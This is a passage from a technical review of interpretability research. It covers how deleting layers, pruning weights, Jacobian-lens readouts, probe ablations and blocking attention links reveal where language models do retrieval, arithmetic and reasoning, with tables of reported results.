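Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed much longer blocks. For a given number of layers, they measured the angle between the stream entering each possible block and the stream leaving it, and removed the block with the smallest angle. They tested the pruned models before and after what they call healing, a short round of fine-tuning that trained small added matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

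Llama-2-70B could lose up to about half of its 80 layers before it failed at question answering, as tested on MMLU and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat as the block of removed layers grew, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, about 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. The Thinker comes from a later generation of Qwen, so it is probably not safe to assume that it could lose half of its layers.

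Accuracy would stay flat and then collapse in both the backup network and the shared network. In the models without fine-tuning, the loss on next-word prediction also rose sharply at about the same point, so the threshold in accuracy isn't the whole explanation. But the sharp rise could mean either that the last backups had gone or that the later layers were receiving input too unfamiliar to use.

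Fine-tuning hides this rise. In the healed models, the loss increased slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, even beyond the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed, so monitoring only the loss would not reveal the failure.

Fine-tuning also hides which layers the intact network depended on. Gromov and colleagues tried a simpler rule, removing the deepest layers except for the last one. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell quickly and the loss rose even with few layers removed. After fine-tuning, the rule worked almost as well as choosing the block by its angle. A good score after fine-tuning therefore shows that the remaining layers can learn to work without the removed block, though they may not have been able to before.

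Gromov and colleagues argue that fine-tuning repairs the mismatch between the layers on either side of the deleted block, rather than teaching the model new facts. This is plausible for MMLU, since a few hundred million tokens of general web text could hardly reteach the knowledge it tests. The MMLU result also depends little on fine-tuning, because when the block was chosen by angle, models without fine-tuning kept their accuracy until nearly as many layers had been removed. Llama-2-70B therefore seems able to answer these questions without a large part of its later layers. But removing any number of those layers lowered accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems and HellaSwag's common-sense questions, so they do contribute to other tasks.

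Mamba can still complete names after losing about half of its layers, and fine-tuning can't explain this because Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used none. After each removal, their greedy search tested every remaining layer again, so it accounted for interactions with the layers already removed. Removing 24 of 48 layers this way takes 48 + 47 + ... + 25 = 876 tests, whereas testing every possible set of 24 would take about 32 trillion.

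A greedy search can't undo an earlier choice. When Su, Xiang and colleagues ran a similar search without repair, it found the best set in only 13 of 20 cases. More than half of Mamba's layers may therefore be removable for this task. Layers 0 and 39 had to stay, so the result doesn't mean that any half of the layers could be removed.

The search also doesn't show what the removed layers did in the intact network. Some may have been idle, while others may have backed up layers that remained. Deleting single layers from the reduced network would help distinguish these cases. If deleting a layer does little harm in the full network but a lot in the reduced one, the removed layers could probably compensate for its loss. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso are similarly cautious about what the tolerance implies for the stream. All the layers may share one format, or the format may change at layers 0 and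 39 and be shared only in between.

### What "distributed" could mean for retrieval

Several layers of the Thinker might each be able to retrieve the whole answer, or many might each add weak evidence for it. Different layers might also retrieve different facts, in which case deleting one layer would make the model fail on a few questions and leave its other answers unchanged. If two layers each serve a different 5% of the questions, deleting both lowers accuracy by 10 points. This equals the sum of the separate drops, so the interaction is zero, just as it would be if each layer helped a little with every question. Telling these two cases apart requires the results for individual questions.

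The idle case is possible too, since the model could have copied "Dallas" from the printed options on the Kennedy clip.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) show how much single-layer tests can miss in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, a study of factual recall in LLaDA-8B. This model fills in masked words and can use the text on both sides of each gap. They hid the subject of a factual sentence so that the model lost the answer, then restored internal values from a run in which the subject was visible. A score of 1 means the restored values fully recovered the answer.

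| Values restored | Score |
|---|---|
| Any single MLP | About 0.03 at most |
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Both of the above | 0.943 |

If the effects of the eight MLPs added up, they would score no more than about 0.24 together, so the interaction is at least 0.54. A positive interaction in a restoration test has the opposite meaning from one in a deletion test. If the MLPs were backups for one another, each would restore much of the answer alone, and restoring all of them would add little. The result therefore suggests that the early MLPs build on one another, and it rules out eight complete copies of the fact. Some of the interaction may come from the probability-based score, because equal additions to the logit raise a low probability by larger and larger amounts.

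Guo and colleagues initially saw a second peak at layers 18 to 25 when they restored ten layers at a time. When they tested these layers one by one, each made only a small contribution, and the peak came from adding these contributions up. The same network therefore had two patterns that could be called "distributed", an early block whose layers were weak alone but powerful together, and a later stretch of layers whose contributions were small and largely redundant. The depths may not carry over to the Thinker, because in LLaDA-8B the words that specify which fact is wanted can influence the subject's position from either side.

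Any joint deletion large enough to stop retrieval may also destroy the model's other abilities, so a convincing test has to be selective. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) shows one way to do this. It disabled the layers, heads and neurons that seemed specialised for recall, and recall accuracy fell by 15% while reasoning hardly changed. Disabling a random set of equal size lowered recall by only 2%. But most of the recall ability survived, so either the set was incomplete or other components took over.

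For the Thinker, the test would need questions that depend on the sound and have no printed options. The score should be how far the right answer leads plausible wrong answers, recorded separately for each question. A deletion would count as damage to retrieval only if the model could still form the event from the sound and give valid answers to questions that require no stored fact, such as naming the sound.

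The experimenter could start by removing every run of consecutive layers between L1 and L46 (1,081 runs), one run at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did for the VGGT family. Comparing these with scattered sets of the same size would show how much of the damage comes from removing neighbours. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) suggests where to look for each pattern. In a circuit for completing names, components that could stand in for each other usually lay close together in depth, while those whose effects added up tended to be far apart.

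To find backups without trying every combination, the experimenter could apply the method of *Conditional Co-Ablation* to whole layers, deleting one promising run of layers and then repeating the single-layer sweep. This step also needs a control, because if deleting a layer now does more damage, that may only mean that a damaged network is more fragile. The increase has to be specific to the deleted run. In GPT-2 small, removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, did not expose the known backups.

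| How retrieval works | What joint deletions should do to the right answer's lead |
|---|---|
| Several layers can each retrieve the answer | Little happens until the last of them goes, then the lead drops steeply |
| Many layers each add some evidence | The lead shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of layers deleted |
| Different layers retrieve different facts | Each question fails after the loss of its own few layers |
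| The interior retrieves nothing | Even long runs have no specific effect on recall |

Real networks may combine these patterns, and interactions between neighbouring layers will bend the straight line expected in the second row. The test could also be inconclusive. If every bypassed run of layers long enough to stop retrieval also stopped the Thinker from recognising the clip or replying sensibly, bypassing whole layers could not isolate retrieval. The experimenter would then have to restrict the deletion to particular positions or parts of a layer.

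## Does the map change with the task and the score?

Picking an answer from a list, finding a value in a prompt and working through a long calculation require different abilities, and perhaps different layers, so a deletion map made with one test may not hold for another. The scoring method also matters, because a network can rank the right option first and still be unable to write the answer.

### Ranking options and writing answers

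Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers) and scored the resulting models on MMLU in three ways. For the two likelihood scores, the model is given the options, and the one to which it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. For the third score, the model generates text freely until it reaches an answer.

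Only the earliest layers mattered when the models were scored by likelihood. When the models had to write their answers to the same questions, deleting middle or deep layers also lowered accuracy substantially.

Song and colleagues then gave LLaMA-3.1-8B other tests.

| Test | What the model does | Score | Layers that mattered, with the largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Picks the most sensible continuation | Likelihood | Early, 30 points |
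| MathQA | Picks the answer to a mathematics problem | Likelihood | Early and middle, 6 points |
| KV Retrieval | Finds the value that belongs to a key | Likelihood | First few, 80 points |
| GSM8K | Writes out the solution to a school mathematics problem | Free generation | Middle and others, at least 60 points |

They conclude that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers, while reasoning depends on middle and deep ones. But the task and the score change together in this comparison. The knowledge and retrieval tests mostly use likelihoods, while GSM8K, the reasoning test, uses free generation. On MMLU, switching to free generation was enough to make deeper layers look important. The GSM8K results also vary between runs. Middle and deep layers mattered most with eight worked examples in the prompt, but shallow and middle layers mattered most in another run with step-by-step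 prompting.

Layers 6, 23 and 35 of Qwen3-8B stood out on GSM8K, where removing one lowered accuracy by more than 50 points in the worst cases. When Song and colleagues removed the attention heads of layer 35 one at a time, losing certain heads lowered accuracy by about 60 points, and they call these reasoning heads. But layer 35 is the last layer, and they report no comparable loss there when they scored MMLU by likelihood, so it may be needed to output the answer rather than to compute it. The Thinker's L47 may be similar, since deleting it garbled a reply but hardly affected accuracy.

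Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, deleted single layers from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested the models on GSM8K, programming problems and summarising articles, which requires free writing but little calculation. The summaries stayed largely stable unless the deletion made the text itself break down. Deleting certain layers sharply lowered scores on mathematics and code, so those layers must do something more specific than help the model write.

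### Which layers does mathematics need?

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) deleted the layers of Qwen-2.5-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B one at a time. The models wrote out solutions to 1,000 GSM8K problems and 500 problems from MATH500, a harder set. The critical layers were 23 in Qwen and 15 and 18 in Llama, and deleting any one of them lowered accuracy by 60% to 80%.

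Apart from the very first layers, the largest drops on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, were only 10% to 30%, and no layer stood out. Removing layer 1 from Qwen, or either one of the first two layers from Llama, left the model unable to write coherent text.

Nepal and colleagues also asked whether further training changes which layers are critical. They compared four versions of each model: the original, one trained to follow instructions, one distilled from a stronger model's solutions, and one trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. The same layers were critical in all four versions and at every level of difficulty.

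Abbes and colleagues offer a possible reason. When they fine-tuned transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, the weights changed most near the output, while bypassing a layer did the most damage near the input. If fine-tuning mainly changes other layers, the critical layers would stay the same. This explanation fits Llama's layers 15 and 18 better than Qwen's layer 23, which is close to the output.

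Critical layers can change how they work even when the map stays the same. Song and colleagues took a distilled version of LLaMA-3.1-8B and restored the original attention output weights one layer at a time. GSM8K accuracy fell by up to 6 points when they restored early or middle layers and changed little when they restored late ones. Distillation had improved what some of those layers do, but deleting a layer doesn't reveal this because it removes the old and new contributions together.

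The errors suggest that the critical layers do something narrower than reasoning. One problem asks how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen set up the right division, 120/0.4, but gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama calculated 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5.

Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic separately, with 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and checked only whether the correct digit was the most probable next token. Deleting layers near the middle of Llama caused large drops in accuracy even though the model had to produce just one token, so long answers alone don't explain why the middle layers are needed. Deleting Qwen's layer 23 also produced many more unbalanced parentheses in code, so that layer is not specific to numbers.

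Nepal and colleagues found that the two critical layers in Llama work differently. At layer 18, removing the MLP did about as much damage as removing the whole layer, and removing attention did very little. At layer 15, both parts mattered. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic experiment on Llama-3, where the model no longer needed attention from layer 17 onwards. Layer 15 may still be gathering the numbers that layer 18 calculates with.

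### What does "retrieval" mean?

Song and colleagues place retrieval in particular layers, mostly shallow ones, whereas Fan and colleagues conclude that it is distributed across the Thinker's interior. The two groups use "retrieval" for different abilities, neither quite the same as recalling a stored fact.

| Meaning of retrieval | Where the answer comes from | Test | Effect of deleting one layer |
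|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an item in the prompt | The prompt | KV Retrieval | Large drops at the first few layers |
| Recalling a stored fact | The weights | TriviaQA | Drops of up to 10% to 30%, no critical layer |
| Surfacing an answer concept | The weights or the prompt | "Dallas" on the Kennedy clip | No single layer needed |

The drop on KV Retrieval is weak evidence that the first layers find items in the prompt. Deleting them also hurt performance on HellaSwag, so the model probably needs them to read any prompt at all. The drop on KV Retrieval may be larger simply because the intact model is nearly perfect at it, so its score can fall further. An older model, LLaMA-1 7B, gives better evidence of localised retrieval, because deleting layer 8 or layer 10 also lowered its accuracy. But removing any one head in layer 8 lowered accuracy by no more than about 5 points.

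Song and colleagues also tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on questions with and without supporting evidence in the prompt. With the evidence, deleting a layer reduced accuracy less, and the difference was greatest for the middle and deep layers. The model has less to recall when the prompt contains the relevant fact, so these layers probably help to recall stored facts, although none is critical. This would fit the idea that factual recall is distributed.

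TriviaQA supports that idea better than the Kennedy clip because its prompts do not contain the answers. Nepal and colleagues also counted a reply as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, so a clumsy reply could still count as successful recall.

Recalling a fact and finding a name in the prompt can depend on different parts of the same network. *Beyond Importance* (2026) replaced the outputs of components in GPT-2 small with their outputs on another prompt. On factual questions, replacing the output of layer 0's MLP destroyed the right answer, while replacing that of layer 9's attention left it intact. The results were reversed when the model had to complete a sentence with a name from the prompt. However, layer 0's MLP helps represent the token, so replacing its output may change the subject of the question rather than remove a stored fact.

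### Rare failures behind a low average

An average can hide a layer's importance even on one task with one score. This happened when *From Observation to Intervention* removed experts from OLMoE. A rise in loss is easier to interpret as a fall in the probability of the token that came next. The table shows both for layer 15, the last layer, with seven of the eight active experts removed.

| Measure over the 500 positions | Rise in loss | Equivalent fall in the token's probability |
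|---|---|---|
| Median | Under 0.02 nats | Under 2% |
| Mean | 0.431 nats | 35% |
| 95th percentile | 2.633 nats | 93% |

At the worst 5% of positions, a token that previously had a probability of 90% would have fallen to about 6% or less.

A few positions can also account for most of the mean increase in loss. At layer 0, removing seven experts raised the mean loss by 0.028 nats, but raised the loss at the worst 5% of positions by at least 0.433 nats. Those positions alone add about 0.022 nats to the mean, so the loss at the rest changed very little on average.

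The same problem could affect any layer sweep. A layer might matter only where the text requires an exact number, a name or a closing bracket. Reporting the worst-affected positions and the kinds of token found there would reveal this.

### Why long answers break first

Multiple-choice tests tolerate more error than written answers do, because the model chooses only once, from a few options. When the model writes an answer, the right token competes with the whole vocabulary, and every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next.

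In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of that competition by setting half of the weights in Qwen3-8B to zero. Unlike deleting layers, this leaves every layer running. They asked questions in nine languages about a passage in the prompt, both with and without answer options. Of the questions that the intact model answered correctly both ways, the damaged model answered about 28% correctly only when given the options.

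In those cases, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5. For example, when asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model generated "Around 1427" and the damaged one generated "the 15th century", but the first token of the correct answer still ranked third. This kind of damage lowers an answer's rank without erasing the answer. Sampling ten replies produced the right answer for 30% of the questions the damaged model had otherwise failed.

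Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't always survive such damage. In smaller Qwen3 models, it fell at least as much as accuracy in free writing.

The length of a solution creates another difficulty. Suppose that a solution is right only if every step is right, that errors are independent, and that a deletion raises the error rate per step from 0.1% to 1%.

| Steps in the solution | Chance of success before the deletion | Chance of success after it |
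|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% |

The deletion would barely lower the score on a one-step test, but the score would collapse on a test with 100 steps. Real models can detect and correct some errors, which makes the decline less steep, but only if the deletion leaves that ability intact.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed layers from two models that write long chains of reasoning, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, and tested the models on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. As they removed more layers from Qwen3-8B, its MMLU accuracy declined gradually, but its AIME accuracy was close to zero once a tenth of the layers had been removed. Averaged over three ways of removing layers, Qwen3-8B solved about 45% of the AIME problems with one layer removed and 15% with two.

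Many models got stuck repeating themselves after layers were removed. Wang and colleagues counted a reply as looping if it repeated the same long phrase at least ten times. Removing one layer from s1.1-7B raised the share of looping replies from 30% to 83%. In Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 10% to 40% with one layer removed and to 100% with two. One reply repeatedly stated that 17 divides 83521-17. Fine-tuning eliminated nearly all of the literal repetition but did not restore the lost accuracy, so the loops were not the only problem.

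Wang and colleagues also deleted each layer separately and found that almost all of them mattered for the AIME problems. Nepal and colleagues' maps, by contrast, have only one or two critical layers beyond the first few. Because s1.1-7B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the models that Nepal and colleagues studied, longer and harder problems may give the same kind of network many more critical layers. With only 30 problems, though, each answer counts for 3.3 points in a single run, so small differences between layers could be noise.

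A model stuck in a loop may already have found the answer. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) set 60% of the weights in a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model to zero. On problems that the intact model had solved, 17% of the damaged model's replies reached the length limit without finishing, while 5% finished with a wrong answer. About 41% of the unfinished replies on this test contained the right answer, typically 13% of the way through the reply.

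Nguyen and colleagues then fed the damaged model correct solutions written by the intact one. Where the intact model had stopped reasoning, the damaged model gave the stop marker a probability of more than 90%. It could still predict the stop marker at the right point in a correct solution, but its own text often failed to reach such a point. Perplexity would not detect this failure because it measures how well the model predicts each next token after correct text, rather than after text the model generated itself.

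Removing layers can have a similar effect. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) reports that two methods of skipping 20% of a reasoning model's layers left it repeating itself until it reached the length limit. But Shrestha and colleagues used arithmetic questions with one-token answers to show that removing layers can also damage the calculation itself, so helping a model stop would not fix everything.

### What a deletion profile has to state

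Two deletion profiles are comparable only if they use the same task, score, prompt format and token positions, or if the researcher can account for the differences.

The map may also depend on the kind of text. Wang and colleagues ranked the layers of Qwen3-8B by how little each changes the direction of its input. On a collection of books, the layers that changed it least were 20, 17 and 21, but on mathematics problems they were 2, 3 and 1. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the ranking hardly depended on the text. This measure is only a rough guide to the damage from deleting a layer, but the damage itself could vary with the text in the same way.

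A profile's description of its score should state whether the model ranked options or wrote its answer, what counted as correct, and how long a reply could be. When Nguyen and colleagues raised the limit from 16,384 to 65,536 tokens, the share of unfinished replies on one test fell from 42.5% to 12.5% at a milder level of damage, while accuracy barely changed. Chance accuracy also limits how far a score can fall. A model that scores 68% on a four-option test can lose 43 points before it is guessing, whereas one that scores 80% on written solutions can lose all 80. Wen and colleagues therefore divide each drop by the number of points the model could lose. Measured this way, the drop was 21% for written solutions and 5% for multiple choice.

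The prompt format can change the apparent damage just as much. In Swahili, Wen and colleagues' pruning lowered accuracy by 23.5 points with no worked example in the prompt and by 5.5 points with one. A profile should therefore state how many examples the prompt contains and whether it lists the possible answers.

A layer can be dispensable while the model reads a prompt but essential while it writes a reply, so the map depends on token position. *POP* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two cases in Llama-3.1-8B.

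| Layers removed | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 79.7% |
| A quarter of the layers, at every position | 65.8% | 0.4% |
| The last 31% of the layers, at prompt positions only | 67.4% | 77.3% |

In the last row, the skipped layers still supplied the information that let later tokens attend to the prompt, and the final prompt token went through the whole network. The rows also differ in which layers He and colleagues removed, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the late layers matter mostly at the positions where the model predicts its reply. Csordás and colleagues got similar results when they skipped layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B.

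Nepal and colleagues measured their GSM8K profiles on 1,000 randomly chosen problems. The score was the share of written solutions, each up to 8,000 tokens long, with a correct final answer. The prompts contained no worked examples, and each deletion applied at every position in the prompt and the reply.

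## Do other methods place the functions at the same depths?

Other methods examine smaller parts of the computation than layer deletion does. Some read concepts from the residual stream at each depth, while others remove a single direction from it or block chosen attention links. Their results match the deletion maps fairly well at the end of the network and less well at the start. Much of the disagreement is only apparent, because information can be readable at a layer the network doesn't need.

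### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that an intermediate state already uses the coordinates of the final one. Gurnee and colleagues instead correct for what the remaining layers normally do in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). For each layer l, they measured how a tiny change in the stream at one position alters the final stream at that position and later ones. The result is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, which they averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

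J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), for positions t′ ≥ t

To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual rescaling and read-out matrix W:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W × norm(J_l h_l))

Replacing J_l with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Averaging keeps effects that recur across contexts. Suppose a nudge in direction u raises the logit of "spider" by 0.2 on every prompt, while a nudge in direction v raises it by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. The averages are 0.2 and 0, so the lens links "spider" to u but not to v.

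On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Similar swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the intended answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions. The model therefore uses at least some of what the lens detects, even though the part of the stream that the lens identifies accounts for at most 10% of the variance.

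### Three bands and their boundaries

Gurnee and colleagues number the depth of Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100 and divide it into three bands. In the sensory band, up to about 38, the lens yields few recognizable concepts. In the workspace band, from about 38 to 92, it yields abstract concepts that persist from one position to the next. In the motor band, above about 92, it mostly yields the next token. The term "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once.

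| Measurement | Near 38 | Near 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the lens's directions between layers | An early block ends | A small late block begins |
| Agreement of the lens with the model's next token | Rises from near zero | Jumps steeply |
| How strongly the lens favours a few words | Rises from near zero | Falls |
| Persistence of the top word across positions | Rises sharply | Falls back towards chance |
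| Number of dimensions the lens's directions span | Rises sharply | Rises again, by less |
| Response to a mixture of two words | Becomes switch-like | Stays switch-like |

Every row except the last depends on the lens, so a fault in the lens could create the boundaries. For the last test, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names, A and B, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They then measured how far the resulting state x lay along the line from the pure-B state to the pure-A state:

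share = (x − x_B) · (x_A − x_B) / ‖x_A − x_B‖²

In the early layers, the share changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38 onwards, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some threshold. So something in the model's processing changes near the first boundary. But the test doesn't show that earlier layers lack nameable concepts, and it doesn't support the boundary at 92. Gurnee and colleagues describe their placement of that boundary as "somewhat post-hoc" and have no principled definition that separates workspace from motor content.

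The late boundary is nevertheless more consistent across models than the early one. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses its own criteria and places the workspace at blocks 4 to 29 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and blocks 6 to 44 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. Both bands end a little after 90% of the depth, as in Sonnet 4.5, but they begin earlier, about an eighth of the way through. The paper also tests the R-lens, a modified lens that gives stronger readings in early layers. With the R-lens, the right concept reached the top ten 15 to 24 percentage points more often than with the Jacobian lens, though better candidate concepts also contributed to the gain.

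Distance from the output may partly explain why the lens shows little in early layers. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found that effects over tens of layers depend so much on the prompt that most of them cancel when averaged. In a version of the looped model Ouro that runs its 48 layers four times, a lens aimed at the final output showed only punctuation during the first three passes. Lenses aimed at the end of each pass showed meaningful content from the second pass onwards. Layers can therefore look empty just because the lens's target is too far away.

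The central finding, that models keep usable intermediate concepts in the stream, has held up in a second model family. Nanda confirmed it on Qwen3.6-27B in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, but wasn't convinced by every finer claim about the structure and suspected that some might not carry over between models. Wang and Reid also found a workspace in that model. In the LessWrong post *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, however, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers on one measure. The post fitted the lens on at most 150 text sequences, compared with 1,000 prompts in the original work, but Nanda reports good results with only ten. Small models may have less of a workspace, a possibility Gurnee and colleagues leave open.

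### How the bands compare with deletion maps

If the Thinker's boundaries fell at the same proportional depths as Sonnet 4.5's, they would be at about L18 and L44. Fan and colleagues put them at L17 and L39, so their motor band includes about five layers that would be workspace by Sonnet 4.5's proportions.

Single-layer deletion hardly distinguishes the three bands: after L0, the average effect on the Thinker's accuracy was about one point or less in each. In text models too, deletion maps usually show a sharp break after the first layer rather than a third of the way through. These results are compatible with the bands, because forming a nameable concept could take many layers without depending on any particular one.

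The methods agree better about the final layers. The lens readout switches to the next token there, at about the depth where Lad and colleagues found suppression neurons taking over from prediction neurons. Restoring the Thinker's audio positions also stopped helping by the motor band. These results suggest that the final layers mostly work on the immediate output, which fits the severe damage that deleting the last layer does to many text models.

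The lens shows the order of the intermediate steps, which deletion maps do not. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. 21 reaches the top at a depth of about 71, 42 follows roughly eight points later, and 49 reaches it only in the final layers. Activation patching gave the same order.

Gurnee and colleagues also deleted parts of a model's processing, but they removed contents instead of layers. At each position, across a range of layers, they removed the ten directions the lens ranked highest, except those for words the intact model was about to output. With the widest range of layers, performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero, while performance on MMLU and sentiment classification barely changed.

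On GSM8K's mathematics problems, bypassing certain middle layers destroyed models' ability to write out solutions. On the same problems, removing the lens's contents did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing the steps down reduces the need to hold them internally. A bypassed layer, by contrast, is missing from the computation of every step, written or not.

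Even a clear reading doesn't show that a model is using the concept for its current task. When a model was given a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language it named and changed the author from "García Márquez" to "Hugo", but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

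### What a probe can read and what a deletion removes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a network's internal state. Researchers often then ablate the direction the probe uses. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested whether the resulting damage shows that the model depends on the property.

The main example is Mamba-130M, a 24-layer model that Jiang fine-tuned to track how deeply brackets are nested. At each layer, Jiang trained a linear probe to read the depth from the stream and found the unit direction w that the probe relied on. The ablation then removed that direction from the state h:

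h′ = h − (h · w)w

Jiang scores the damage as a share of the accuracy above chance, so 100 means that accuracy falls to chance. The damage was 46.29 points at L19 and 0.67 at L23, the last layer. Over the same layers, the probe's accuracy rose to its peak of 99.0%. Nesting depth was therefore easiest to decode at the last layer, even though removing the direction that carried it did among the least damage there.

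The ablation doesn't remove the information, so it can't show that the model no longer needs it by that depth. Suppose a network writes the same value y in two coordinates, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. Performance collapses if the network's later layers use the first coordinate and doesn't change if they use the second. Either way, y is still present, so the ablation hasn't tested whether the network could work without it.

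Jiang checked for this by training a new probe after each ablation. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs on small four-layer networks. Single-direction ablation therefore measures how fragile the network is to losing one direction and does not test necessity.

In a better test, Jiang removed the direction, trained a new probe, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than chance or the process reached a set limit. As a control, Jiang removed the same number of random directions. On two simpler tasks, tracking whether a count is odd or even and composing permutations, removing one direction had reduced the small networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Repeated removal reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while removing random directions reduced it by no more than 3.9%.

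In the larger Mamba model, this test reverses the impression from the last layers.

| What Jiang removed from Mamba-130M on the bracket task | Loss of above-chance accuracy |
|---|---|
| The probe's direction at L19 | 46% |
| The probe's direction at L23 | 0.7% |
| 256 directions found by successive probes, at a layer from L20 to L23 | 71% |
| 256 random directions at the same layer | 10% |

The layer in the last two rows varies because, for each of four training runs, Jiang used the first layer where the depth was readable. The runs differed widely, and after the removal a new probe could still read the depth with 49% accuracy, compared with 9% for guessing. But the result does show that a near-zero effect of one direction at L23 does not mean the model had finished using the information.

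In one exception, a run on the odd-or-even task, removing 23 directions left a new probe no better than chance, but the network still solved the task. The information may have survived in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or the network may not have needed it at that layer.

An identity skip leaves everything that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. If a concept is already in the stream, a harmless skip doesn't show whether the model needs that concept. A researcher could check this by training a new probe just after the skipped layer. If the probe can still decode the concept, the experiment has tested the layer's contribution, not whether the model needs the concept.

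Wang and Reid found two more ways for a removal to look harmless. In one ablation, removing a single direction had no effect, but removing ten did. In Ouro, they had to repeat a removal in every remaining pass, because each pass tended to rebuild the missing content.

### Blocking chosen attention links

Finer cuts can also follow information from one position to another. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied Laya, a 28-layer model that answers a question about a text by choosing among options. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token where the model reads off the option's score. The description is supposed to define the option, but the model often relies on the name instead.

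To measure this shortcut, Khan and colleagues paired each name with another option's description and counted how often the model chose the option with the right name but the wrong description. A fine-tuned version did so on 66.9% of 320 questions. Then, in selected layers, they blocked only the attention from each marker to the name beside it.

| Intervention | How often the model follows the name |
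|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| Marker-to-name links blocked in layer 16 | 25.7% |
| Marker-to-name links blocked in layers 14 to 17 | 16.2% |
| Marker-to-name links blocked in layers 16 to 19 | 15.0% |
| Marker-to-description links blocked in layers 14 to 17 | 86.2% |
| All attention in layer 12 replaced with its average | 54.7% |

Blocking the name links in layer 16 lowered the shortcut by 41.2 points, the largest effect of any single layer. Blocking them in all of layers 14 to 17 had a larger effect, so the model reads the name several times. This barely changed accuracy on the original questions, which went from 90.3% to 90.0%.

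The last row is the closest to an ordinary layer ablation, although it leaves the MLPs running. When Khan and colleagues removed all the attention in one layer, layer 12 had the largest effect, and removing layer 16's attention didn't lower the shortcut by even five points. A map made this way would have missed layer 16, the most important layer. This is probably because the markers take information from both the name and the description around layer 16, and the two push the choice in opposite directions. Removing both changes the choice little, while cutting only the name links shifts it. Two large effects nearly cancel here, as in the standing opposition in the dose law.

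A probe would also have suggested the wrong depth. It could identify an option's name from the marker's state with at least 90% accuracy as early as layer 0, but blocking the name links anywhere in layers 0 to 7 changed the shortcut by at most 0.6 points. Before the experiment, Khan and colleagues had predicted in writing that the name would enter the decision in the first third of the network.

Activation patching supports the later depth. Copying in marker states from the original question repaired almost none of the damage before layer 13, but 90% of it at layer 16 on the two sets of options used to choose the components. Copying in the name tokens' states worked until layer 15 and then lost its effect. Information about the name therefore passes to the markers at about layer 16, much as information about the sound passes from the audio positions to the text in related audio models.

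An ablation can also show that a model retains a behaviour it seems to have lost. Khan and colleagues trained another version of the model on shuffled names, and it followed the name on only 11.2% of the questions. When they blocked its description links in layers 14 to 17, the rate went back up to 55.9%. The training had strengthened the description's influence without removing the route by which the model reads the name.

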